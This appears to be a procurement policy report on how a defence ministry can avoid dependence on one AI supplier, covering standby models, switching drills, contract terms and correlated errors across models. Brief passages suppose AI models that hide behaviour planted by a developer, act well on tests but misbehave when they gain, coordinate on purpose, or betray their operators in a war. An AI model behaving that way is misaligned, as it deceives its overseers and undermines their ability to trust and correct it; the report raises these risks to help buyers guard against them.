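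In other cases officials did not ask for rival bids. When the Navy's ship-systems command wanted to move its software from an older cloud arrangement to a new one, the agency that runs JWCC gave the work to AWS. GAO's *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that moving to any other company would cost $75 million and cause a delay of at least 36 months. The order was worth about $76 million, so a rival would have had to do the work for almost nothing to be cheaper overall. GAO did not decide whether the estimate justified skipping the competition, because the small company that complained did not hold a JWCC contract and only the other contract holders, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, could have brought that challenge.

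The same thing can happen outside JWCC. The Air Force's Cloud One programme lists the same four companies, but in January 2026 the Air Force gave AWS a $581 million contract without competition, according to Washington Technology's *AWS lands $581M sole source deal under Air Force Cloud One program* (2026).

AWS may be the best supplier for this work, and it may keep its prices down because a future office could choose Microsoft. But an office that needs three years to leave AWS gets little protection from the Pentagon's contracts with three other companies. Each order also gives AWS more experience of the department's systems and puts more software on its cloud, so the next office has more reason to choose it.

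An AI panel could develop in the same way, and a buyer would need figures for each job to see it. A ministry with four offices could give each one a different developer's model, and its totals would show four suppliers with 25% each, although every office relied on only one. For each job, the ministry needs to know what share of the work the second supplier did in the past few months, how many companies bid in the last competition, and how often the leading supplier has lost share. It should count completed tasks as well as money, because a cheap model may do most of the work for a small part of the budget.

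GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, could provide an early test of whether offering several models keeps suppliers competing, now that ChatGPT and Grok have joined Gemini there. If, a year after the other two arrived, nearly all users still choose Gemini for the jobs they began with it, even where another model scores better on those jobs, the portal will in practice have only one supplier.

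## Keeping a replacement ready and what it costs

A supplier that does a tenth of the work well may still be unable to take over the rest at short notice. It would first need security approval, connections to other software, tests for each job, instructions that suit its model, trained staff and enough computers. The Pentagon spent about seven months on these things while it moved off Claude. A buyer can do much of this in advance, but it has to pay for the preparation every year, even if it never loses its main supplier.

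### What the buyer has to duplicate

Security approval can take more than half a year even when everyone wants it to succeed. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9 that ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work. In June a company official expected it in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), but it went live on August 31, 203 days after the announcement. A former defence official told Nextgov that one agency builds a separate environment for the model while the National Security Agency looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. Someone also has to find computing power, keep track of each user's security conditions and compile the data the model will use.

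Insiders quoted in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) gave early estimates of three months to more than a year for a replacement on classified networks. Joe Saunders, who runs a security contractor, put certification at 12 to 18 months in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The actual time was seven months, well below his figure, but the Pentagon's leaders were pushing hard for the change, and a routine replacement would get less attention.

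Each office has to test a new model on its own work, even if the model is already approved. Vincent reports that ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini are all cleared for sensitive unclassified data, but eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* points out that this clearance covers the environment and the information in it, not accuracy at any task.

Integrating a replacement means reconnecting everything that fed the old model or used its output. Defense One's sources expected operators to reconfigure their data inputs and re-examine how they shared data with the intelligence agencies, which also used Claude. Palantir had built many of the instructions and workflows in Maven with Anthropic's coding tool, and Air Force Times reports that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. A ministry that adds a second model may also have to approve a second cloud. A defence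 official told Defense One that Claude reached the classified networks first partly because it was the easiest model to deploy on Amazon's cloud, the one the Pentagon uses most. Google runs Gemini on its own cloud.

The cost of training is hard to estimate. One official told Air Force Times that staff were already using Excel to do manually the queries that Claude used to handle, and developers expected to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Scientific American reports that people with the most customised workflows are the most exposed to a change. They have the most to relearn, and a ministry could reduce the disruption by having them use the second model one day a month.

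A standby model needs spare computing capacity to take over from the main one, which is easy to forget because the standby works without it until an emergency. If the standby normally handles a tenth of the requests, it needs ten times as much capacity when the main model becomes unavailable. The military version of ChatGPT runs separately from the commercial one, so the developer probably can't shift machines from its public service to the military one. The ministry can pay for chips that sit idle most of the time, or it can decide in advance which jobs will wait in an emergency.

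### Moving instructions and tools between models

Much of an AI system's usefulness comes from the prompt and the harness around the model. The prompt is the written instructions the model receives with a request. The harness, or scaffold, is software that gives the model tools, such as a search function or a file editor, and controls what happens after each step. Engineers adjust both until they work well with one model, and have to test them to learn how well they work with another.

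Even a newer model from the same developer can break prompts that used to work. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how their company, Tursio, used OpenAI's GPT-4-32k in software that turns ordinary questions into database queries. OpenAI gave a year's notice before retiring that model, but only three months' notice for its replacement, GPT-4.5-preview. Prompts that had passed every test on the original model passed 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. Among other mistakes, the newer models treated a column called TIMES_LATE as a measure of time. With rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

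Tursio's customers run thousands of queries a day. At 5,000 queries, a 2% failure rate would mean 100 failures, and some of them would look like ordinary answers.

Results are less predictable when prompts move between different models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) took prompts that suited one of 11 models and gave them to the others, on a test of reasoning about sentences, which reduced accuracy by 1.4% on average. Results were better on chess puzzles in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), where 31 of 49 such transfers helped, 16 hurt and two made no difference. A ministry can therefore start with its old prompts, but it can't assume they are better than a plain instruction.

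The harness can matter more. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, built an agent that handled a company's budget requests. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model, the agent was right 97.3% of the time. With a small open model in the same harness, accuracy fell to 75%. They then had another AI adapt the harness. It gave the small model a fixed plan, removed tools the model didn't need and stopped it from sending the same message twice, and accuracy rose to 98.3%. But across seven tasks and three small models, adaptation produced a significant improvement in only 16 of 21 combinations and closed the gap with the frontier model in only seven.

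Other experiments found that harnesses transfer well. *HarnessNet* (2026) developed one with a Qwen model and found similar gains with a Gemma model, which comes from a different developer. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), a harness tuned for Claude Opus 4.6 raised the success rate of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 from 30.0% to 35.6%. These findings are compatible with the budget example, because a good harness contains task knowledge that helps any model but also leaves some things for the model to work out, and a weaker model may fail at those. Yang and colleagues found that frontier models often do well even with a general-purpose harness. The 22-point drop is therefore a better guide to falling back on a small model than to swapping one frontier model for another.

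Extra training can tie a model to its harness more tightly. *DCAS* (2026) tested open models that their developers had trained for programming work in one harness. One of them solved 49.7% of the problems in that harness and 20.4% in another. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) concludes that a harness optimised for one model becomes coupled to how that model plans and acts. A ministry that pays for custom training should check that the training doesn't also lock it in.

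Public rankings are a poor way to choose a standby because a model's score depends partly on its harness. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study in which changing only the harness moved a model's score by up to 28 points, and another in which the models' ranking changed with the harness. A comparison inside the current supplier's harness will tend to favour that supplier. A fairer trial would give engineers a fixed period, say two weeks, to adapt the harness to the candidate before comparing it with the current model.

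A small change in average compliance can mean a large change in the failure rate. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured how often agents complied after coming under pressure, and found differences of 0.7 to 3.3 percentage points between the underlying models. Agents complied 97.1% of the time on the best model and 93.8% on the worst, so moving from the best to the worst would more than double the failure rate, from 2.9% to 6.2%.

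### Three levels of readiness

A buyer can prepare a replacement to different degrees:

| Level of readiness | In place beforehand | Left to do after a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Contract only | Price and terms | Approval, integration, tests, prompts, training and capacity |
| Tested standby that does some of the work | Approval, integration and tested prompts for the main jobs, with some trained staff | Adding capacity, training other staff and covering rare jobs |
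| Two systems doing the same work in parallel | Everything, at full scale | Finding another standby |

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI were at the lowest level of readiness for classified work. The middle level removes most of the delay in switching because the standby handles real requests every day, so staff find faults before an emergency. Parallel running also lets the buyer compare the two systems' answers, but the buyer has to pay for all the work twice.

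Commercial buyers often use several models, which makes the middle level look achievable. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models through one standard connection. Programmers can also name some of those models as fallbacks. In early 2025, all four popular apps in the study used a mix of models. The two coding apps relied most on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. The Pentagon's portal may be developing the same way, since a defence official told Nextgov that he liked Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text.

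However, an organisation can use several models and still have no standby. Fradkin's figures combine all of an app's users, so one programmer may use only Claude while another uses only Gemini. An official who uses Gemini for every search and ChatGPT for every memo has not tried either model on the other's task. Fradkin's data also come from one marketplace where programming and role-play are unusually common.

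Fradkin found that demand for models persisted even where switching was easy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens (the chunks of text that models process) and scored 60.4% on a coding test without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, but Claude remained more popular. Users may have seen qualities the test missed or stayed out of habit. In either case, a standard connection does not by itself make people ready to change models.

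### What a standby is worth

In the ministry's example, a ready replacement cuts the loss caused by a sudden withdrawal from $2 billion to $400 million, a saving of $1.6 billion. If the chance of such a withdrawal is 10% a year, the expected saving is $160 million a year. A standby that costs $50 million a year therefore leaves the ministry $110 million a year better off on average.

The general rule needs three more quantities. Let *p* be the yearly chance of losing the main supplier, *s* the share of such events that also remove the standby, and *C* the standby's yearly cost. The standby pays for itself if:

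*p × (1 − s) × $1.6 billion > C*

At a cost of $50 million, the standby stops paying when the yearly chance falls below about 3%. If half of the events that remove the main supplier also remove the standby, the expected saving halves to $80 million, and the chance has to be above about 6%. The table gives the average yearly gain or loss after paying for the standby:

| Yearly chance of losing the main supplier | Standby always survives | Standby survives half the time |
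|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$18 million | −$34 million |
| 5% | $30 million | −$10 million |
| 10% | $110 million | $30 million |
| 20% | $270 million | $110 million |

The yearly chance of losing a supplier is the hardest number to estimate. The Pentagon has lost the main AI company on an important programme twice in about nine years, when Google left Project Maven and when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. That would suggest about 20% a year, but two cases are far too few for a reliable rate. Both companies also kept working for months before they left, so the chance of a sudden loss is probably lower. A ministry with a firm handover clause should count only the events that the clause would not cover.

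The same arithmetic helps to decide between a standby and parallel running. Suppose the standby needs five days to take over and each day of delay costs the ministry $8 million. A withdrawal then costs $40 million more than it would with an instant replacement. If the chance of a withdrawal is 10% a year, removing that delay is worth $4 million a year, which would rarely justify doing all the work twice. Parallel running makes more sense for a few jobs where even an hour's gap is dangerous, or where the buyer also wants one system to check the other.

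The buyer may have to spend part of the $50 million even if it stays with one company. Developers retire their models every year or so, and the buyer then has to run tests and rewrite prompts for the new model. It can use the same test set for the next Claude and the next Gemini.

### A model that the supplier cannot withdraw

Commercial suppliers can stop providing a model. A government that has downloaded an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, can run it on its own computers for as long as it likes. However, open-weight models are less capable than the most advanced models.

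Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research organisation Epoch AI, using a different index, found that the gap had averaged four months since January 2026. These figures may understate the gap, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions.

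A fallback also becomes outdated while it waits. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and it fell another 29 days behind over the next 29 days. If a government began approving Ergo now and took as long as the Pentagon took with ChatGPT, it would be about 380 days behind when it was ready. Speeding up approval could therefore improve the fallback more than waiting for a better open-weight model.

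How much the gap matters depends on the job. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that Kimi came 13th among all models in a ranking based on more than 17,500 real working sessions, but beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of command-line work. The article puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. A defence ministry may also refuse to use a Chinese model for fear of behaviour that its developer has hidden in it.

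For routine work, the fallback can be much smaller. With adapted harnesses, Yang and colleagues' best small model achieved 89.7% of the frontier model's performance at 4% of the cost. It could run on modest equipment, but engineers would have to adapt each harness in advance.

An open-weight fallback is most valuable to a ministry that could lose both commercial suppliers at once. If the fallback were ready immediately and 60% as good as the main system, it would reduce the loss from $2 billion to $800 million whenever both suppliers disappeared. If the main supplier has a 10% chance of disappearing each year, and the standby disappears with it half the time, the fallback would save an average of $60 million a year on top of what the standby saves. It would not help if both suppliers failed because of a problem that also affected the government's own computers, such as a flaw in a common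 chip.

### Contract terms that keep exit possible

A buyer can prepare a replacement much more easily if it owns what it would need to take to a new supplier. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) set rules on this for US civilian agencies. The memorandum, M-25-22, came from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, and has applied to new and renewed AI contracts since the autumn of 2025. Contracts must include terms that keep the cost of switching from becoming prohibitive. Its examples are knowledge transfer, portable data and models, government rights to code and models produced under the contract, and transparent licensing and pricing.

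The developer of a frontier model is very unlikely to hand over the weights of its main product, so an agency can realistically take only its data, its prompts, the code that connects the model to other systems, its records of past answers and any examples it used for custom training. Rights to the prompts are particularly important when an integrator wrote them, as Palantir did for Maven. Knowledge transfer should cover the faults engineers found and their workarounds, which may not be written down.

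Pricing transparency matters because a discount can make it expensive to keep a standby supplier. Suppose a supplier charges $100 million a year but offers 15% off if it gets all the work. A ministry that gives a tenth of the work to a rival at the same list price loses the discount and pays $100 million instead of $85 million. M-25-22 suggests that agencies favour bidders who avoid minimum spending requirements, exclusive discounts and tying one product to another.

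The memorandum also requires terms that let agencies test a system regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year. For independent evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined themselves, which the supplier should not be able to see. They can then use the same data to judge a replacement. A supplier can't tune its model to questions it has never seen, so this comparison is fairer than one based on published scores.

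These rules have two gaps. They do not apply to national security systems or the intelligence agencies, so they would not have covered the classified work for which the Pentagon relied on Claude. The final handover also begins when an agency decides not to extend a contract, which is too late if the supplier disappears first. An agency should therefore collect current copies of its prompts, code and records throughout the contract and store them where the supplier can't cut off access.

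### When one of two suppliers fails to deliver

NASA's Commercial Crew programme shows the risk of counting on a second supplier before it has done the job. After the Space Shuttle retired in 2011, the United States had to buy seats on Russian rockets to send its astronauts to the International Space Station. In 2014 NASA gave Boeing a contract worth up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX one worth up to $2.6 billion to each develop a way to carry crews.

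SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, did not carry any until June 2024, and on that flight it leaked helium and several thrusters failed. NASA brought it home empty. Its two astronauts, who had expected to be away for about eight days, stayed for nine months and returned in a SpaceX capsule.

Boeing had far more experience of human spaceflight than SpaceX and was getting more money. If NASA had chosen only Boeing, it might have depended on Russia for years longer, including after the invasion of Ukraine, although Boeing might have moved faster with the whole budget. Hiring both companies gave NASA one working spacecraft, which was enough to restore American flights but left no standby. In July 2024, while engineers were still investigating Boeing's Starliner, a failed satellite launch grounded SpaceX's rocket for about two weeks, leaving NASA with no American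 spacecraft that it could confidently launch with a crew.

If each supplier independently has a 30% chance of failing to deliver, a buyer that signs two has a 91% chance that at least one will deliver but only a 49% chance that both will. Signing three raises the chance that at least two will deliver to 78%. A buyer that needs a main supplier and a standby should therefore consider starting with three.

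Both of NASA's contracts had fixed prices and paid for milestones, so Boeing, rather than NASA, had to absorb more than $2 billion in losses. An AI buyer could similarly pay its standby supplier a small fee for signing and most of the money for demonstrating that it can take over.

### Rehearsing the switch

In a switching drill, staff turn off the main model and do their work with the replacement. Engineers can do much of the testing first on copies of past work. Tripathi and colleagues drew 110 test questions from hundreds of customers' workloads and divided them into three levels of difficulty, the hardest of which included questions that had failed in earlier changes of model. They run the questions on a new model, rewrite the prompts for any that fail and repeat until all pass. Then they run the software's ordinary tests and add questions for anything new they find.

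This procedure tests the software but not the people, the capacity or the connections to other systems. A live drill should cover those as well:

| What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Switching time | Record when the standby does the urgent work adequately, and when it does all of it |
| Quality | Have experts grade both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them |
| Mistakes that staff miss | Plant known errors in the standby's answers and count how many staff catch |
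| Capacity | Send the standby the full load at the busiest hour |
| Hidden dependence | Block the main supplier's accounts, records and support staff too |
| Return | Time the move back, and check that no work disappears |

The drill's results replace the guesses in the standby calculation. Suppose the ministry assumed an instant replacement that was 80% as good, but the drill shows that it is 70% as good and takes ten days to start. A sudden withdrawal would then cost $670 million instead of $400 million, and the standby's expected saving would fall from $160 million to $133 million a year. The standby would still be worth its $50 million, and the ministry would know that improving its quality would help more than eliminating the ten-day delay.

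A drill also costs the ministry $2 million a day in lost value if the standby is 80% as good as the main model, and $10 million a day if the standby fails completely. The ministry can limit the loss by testing one office at a time and keeping the main model available in case of danger. If it discovered a complete failure only during a real withdrawal, it would lose $10 million a day until engineers fixed the standby.

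A drill that lasts only a few hours would probably make the standby look better than it is, because staff can save their hardest work until the main model returns. When Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to drop Claude, some staff delayed the change because they expected Anthropic to return, according to Air Force Times. The drill should last several days, long enough that the difficult jobs can't wait.

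## Testing whether different models fail independently

A switching drill shows whether a standby model can take over the main model's work, but not whether the two make the same mistakes. Researchers have studied shared failures since the 1980s, first in separately written computer programs and now in AI models. They have usually found that the systems fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

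### How often two systems fail together

If system A fails on a share *a* of tasks and system B fails on a share *b*, then:

*Chance that both fail = ab + covariance*

The covariance is the part of joint failure that chance does not explain. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) show in *Modelling software design diversity* that the formula holds for any two programs. It is often easier to work with the correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when both systems fail on exactly the same tasks. For two systems that each fail at rate *p*:

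*Chance that both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p)*

Suppose two models are each wrong on 1% of the 100,000 documents a ministry processes in a year. If their errors are independent, both models will be wrong on about 0.01% of the documents, or 10 a year. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will be wrong on about 0.5%, or 500 a year.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that a correlation this high can arise without any contact between the developers, simply because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that 2% of the documents are hard, and that each model gets half of these wrong and everything else right. Each model is then wrong 1% of the time. Even if the models' errors on the hard documents are independent, both fail on a quarter of them, or 0.5% of all documents. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the covariance between the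 failures of separately built systems equals the variance in difficulty, so the systems fail independently only if every task is equally hard.

Their model assumes that both systems find the same tasks hard. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller (1989), drops this assumption. If the second system struggled with a different 2% of the documents, the two would never fail together, which is even better than independence. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could show this in advance for a real system, but the result gives buyers a reason to look for systems with different weaknesses.

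A less accurate model can therefore be the better partner if its errors overlap less with the main model's. If the main model is wrong on 1% of tasks and an equally accurate partner's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with its own, both are wrong on 0.5% of tasks. With a partner that is wrong on 4% of tasks but has an error correlation of 0.1, both are wrong on about 0.2%. However, staff would have more disagreements to settle, because exactly one model would be wrong on about 4.5% of tasks instead of 1%. If the second partner were wrong on 20% of tasks, joint errors would rise to 0.6% and the first partner would be better.

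When a ministry averages several models' numerical estimates, the useful quantity is the effective number of sources. If *n* models have errors of similar size and each pair correlates at *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent models:

*Effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

| Correlation between errors | 2 models count as | 4 models count as | 100 models count as |
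|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.78 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

At a correlation of 0.78, the ministry gains almost nothing by consulting more models.

### The experiment with 27 programs

In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write their own version of a program and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. Engineers soon used versions of the idea. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control parts of its wings, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. The expected gain in reliability depended on the programs failing independently, but nobody had properly tested whether they did.

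In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

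Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, more than one would have failed in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

Students at universities 3,000 miles apart had made the same kinds of mistake. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding led to wrong results in borderline cases. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. This omission caused one program to fail in 231 cases and another in 37, all of which were among the 231.

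Majority voting still reduced failures on average. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.07% for single programs and 0.004% for groups of three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups would have been roughly 0.0001%. But Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

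The reply was to Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the programs were small, that the students had worked too casually, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the shared faults. They pointed to a UCLA experiment in which six programs had very few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults in two programs can make both fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. The team's 64-page specification also prescribed which algorithms to use, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led team that included one of Knight and Leveson's critics then studied 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

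That replication makes the main result hard to dismiss, at least for small programs written by students. The critics could still be right that a better process would reduce shared failures, but they had no measurements to show it. Knight and Leveson concluded that nobody should calculate a system's reliability by assuming that its versions fail independently, not that N-version programming was useless.

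Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have returned to the idea now that AI writes code cheaply. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems in five languages. Majority voting produced less than half the improvement it would have if the models had failed independently, and no group of models beat the best single one. Using different models reduced shared failures the most. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, so a ministry can't get two independent models by giving one model two prompts.

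### Shared errors among AI models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of mistakes on exam questions. It uses existing answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In one set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In another set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

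Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A government that buys only the best models, even from several suppliers, is therefore more likely to get models that make the same mistakes.

These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they do not give the chance that both are wrong. Staff can notice a joint error only if the two wrong answers differ. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A ministry would therefore do better to send disagreements to a lawyer than to let the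 models vote.

Forecasts have shown even stronger correlations. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. Removing the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training raised the average to 0.78. All three models also overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts can't remove an error they share.

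Some of this correlation is unavoidable. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors, because every outcome would surprise them equally. But the models could have forecast much better, since the human crowd on the same forecasting site had only about half their error on a standard measure. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between individual human forecasters, but those figures come from other research, so the comparison is only a rough guide. The three models are also now old.

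More recent studies have found correlations that are lower but still far from zero. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Errors by frontier models from different developers correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Six frontier judges counted as only about 1.9 independent ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Errors by different models correlated at 0.59, so 30 estimates from different models would count as about 1.65 independent ones.

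*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also reports that errors by frontier judges and open-weight judges correlated at only 0.07. The open-weight models were less accurate, but the earlier arithmetic shows that a less accurate partner can still leave fewer joint errors. The open-weight model that a ministry keeps as a fallback might therefore also be useful as a checker.

A buyer with more than two models can't use the correlations between pairs to work out how often all of them will fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that all of them were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in a harder set, or about 3% in each. A standard formula that used only the average correlation between pairs predicted far fewer shared failures. The gap remained when only one model per developer was included. The exact rate is uncertain with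 so few cases, but a ministry that relies on four models should count how often all four fail together.

It would be useful to predict which models will fail independently before paying for a full test. Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to do this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected about 190,000 answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much the models in each of the 703 pairs differed. One measure compared the meanings of their answers. The other used a compression program, which shortens text by finding repeated patterns, so two models' answers compress better together when they share patterns. The researchers adjusted the compression measure for how often each character appeared, so that it reflected the order of the characters.

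They then compared both measures with the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of exam questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure was 0.167 among the pairs that the compression measure rated most similar and 0.086 among those it rated most different. Difference in meaning did not predict shared failure, which was 0.141 at one end and 0.139 at the other, so two models can give answers that differ in meaning and still make the same mistakes.

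The relationship with the compression measure had the same direction in all ten sets, but it was modest, and statistically clear in only four. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than they would by chance. A buyer could use the measure to choose which models to test, but would still need to test them.

### Choosing what to count as chance

All claims of excess agreement depend on how much agreement the researcher expected. Kim and colleagues assumed that unconnected models would choose among the wrong answers at random. But if one wrong answer is especially plausible, unconnected models will often both choose it. A mistake in the answer key would also cause good models to be marked wrong on the same question, which may partly explain why more accurate models seem to share more errors.

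Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) develop this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They reanalysed the data from Kim and colleagues, who included Garg, using a method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. They then measured whether models agreed more than those estimates predicted. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than predicted.

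But the new method can also hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the models' errors looked unrelated. If all the models in a comparison fail on the same question, the method attributes the failures to the question's difficulty. The similarity appeared only when the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. In the larger set of models, some remaining clusters matched the models' origins rather than their skill in particular subjects, so the researchers concluded that some of the excess agreement there was real.

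This dispute matters less to a buyer than it might seem. Shared difficulty caused the joint failures in Eckhardt and Lee's model, and correcting for it statistically does not remove them. Knight and Leveson wrote that from an operational viewpoint "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". A ministry that wants to know how many errors will get past both models needs the raw rate of joint failure. The baseline becomes important when the ministry wants to know whether another supplier would help. A third model will probably fail too if the first two fail because the task is very hard, but it may succeed if they fail because of something they have in common that it lacks.

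### What exam errors cannot show

This evidence covers only wrong answers, but a ministry could also lose two models at once if both refused the same order, went offline on the same day or misbehaved in the same crisis. Such events depend on things like the companies' policies, data centres and owners, so a correlation of 0.5 between exam errors doesn't mean that half of the events that remove one supplier will also remove the other.

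Exam results are even weaker evidence about misalignment. A misaligned model might answer every question correctly and misbehave only when it had something to gain, and two such models might coordinate on purpose. The correlation between their answers to ordinary questions would neither rule this out nor show that it was likely.

Measuring very rare failures also takes too many tests. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it takes about 4,600 trials without a failure to be 99% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, and about 46,000 for 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. A ministry can't use tests to learn the chance that both its models will betray it in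 a war, though it can measure how often both misread a document.

### A test on the buyer's own tasks

A ministry can measure shared errors directly by giving both models a few thousand tasks from its own work, including plenty of rare cases. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) prove in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that several models can be accurate overall and still all fail on a rare kind of case missing from their training data. Since rare cases will be more common in the test than in daily work, the ministry should weight the results to match daily work.

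Experts have to establish the right answers without help from either model. Knight and Leveson criticised two earlier experiments for treating agreement between programs as proof of correctness, which hid any errors the programs shared. Using a third AI as the judge can also hide shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

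Each model should attempt every task several times, with the prompts and tools it would have in actual use. Tieman and Markou used five attempts. If a model is wrong once in five attempts, asking again will usually reveal the error, but if it is wrong every time, only another model or a person can reveal it. Staff should record refusals and crashes separately from wrong answers, because two models that refuse the same work can't replace each other for that work.

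Suppose that the ministry tests its main model and a second model on 2,000 tasks, with these results:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both models right | 1,830 |
| Only the main model wrong | 50 |
| Only the second model wrong | 70 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 20 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 30 |

Of 2,000 tasks, the main model gets 100 wrong (5%) and the second model gets 120 wrong (6%). If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6 tasks. Both are wrong on 50, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.43.

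The second model is still useful as a checker. It disagrees with the main model on 70 of the main model's 100 errors, and the other 30 go unnoticed. Staff would have to review 140 disagreements, and the main model would be right in half of them. If the ministry can't review 7% of its work, it could use the second model only on decisions where an error would be serious.

The ministry should then find out how much of the overlap comes from difficulty. Experts should rate the tasks before the test, because ratings based on the models' own results could hide what the models have in common, as they did with OpenAI's models. Suppose that the experts rate 400 of the tasks as hard:

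| Tasks | Main model wrong | Second model wrong | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 hard | 84 | 100 | 21 | 46 |
| 1,600 routine | 16 | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |

After this adjustment, chance would produce about 21 joint errors instead of 6. That still leaves 29 unexplained, so a model from another developer may be worth testing. But the experts' two categories are crude, and a finer scale might explain more of the joint errors.

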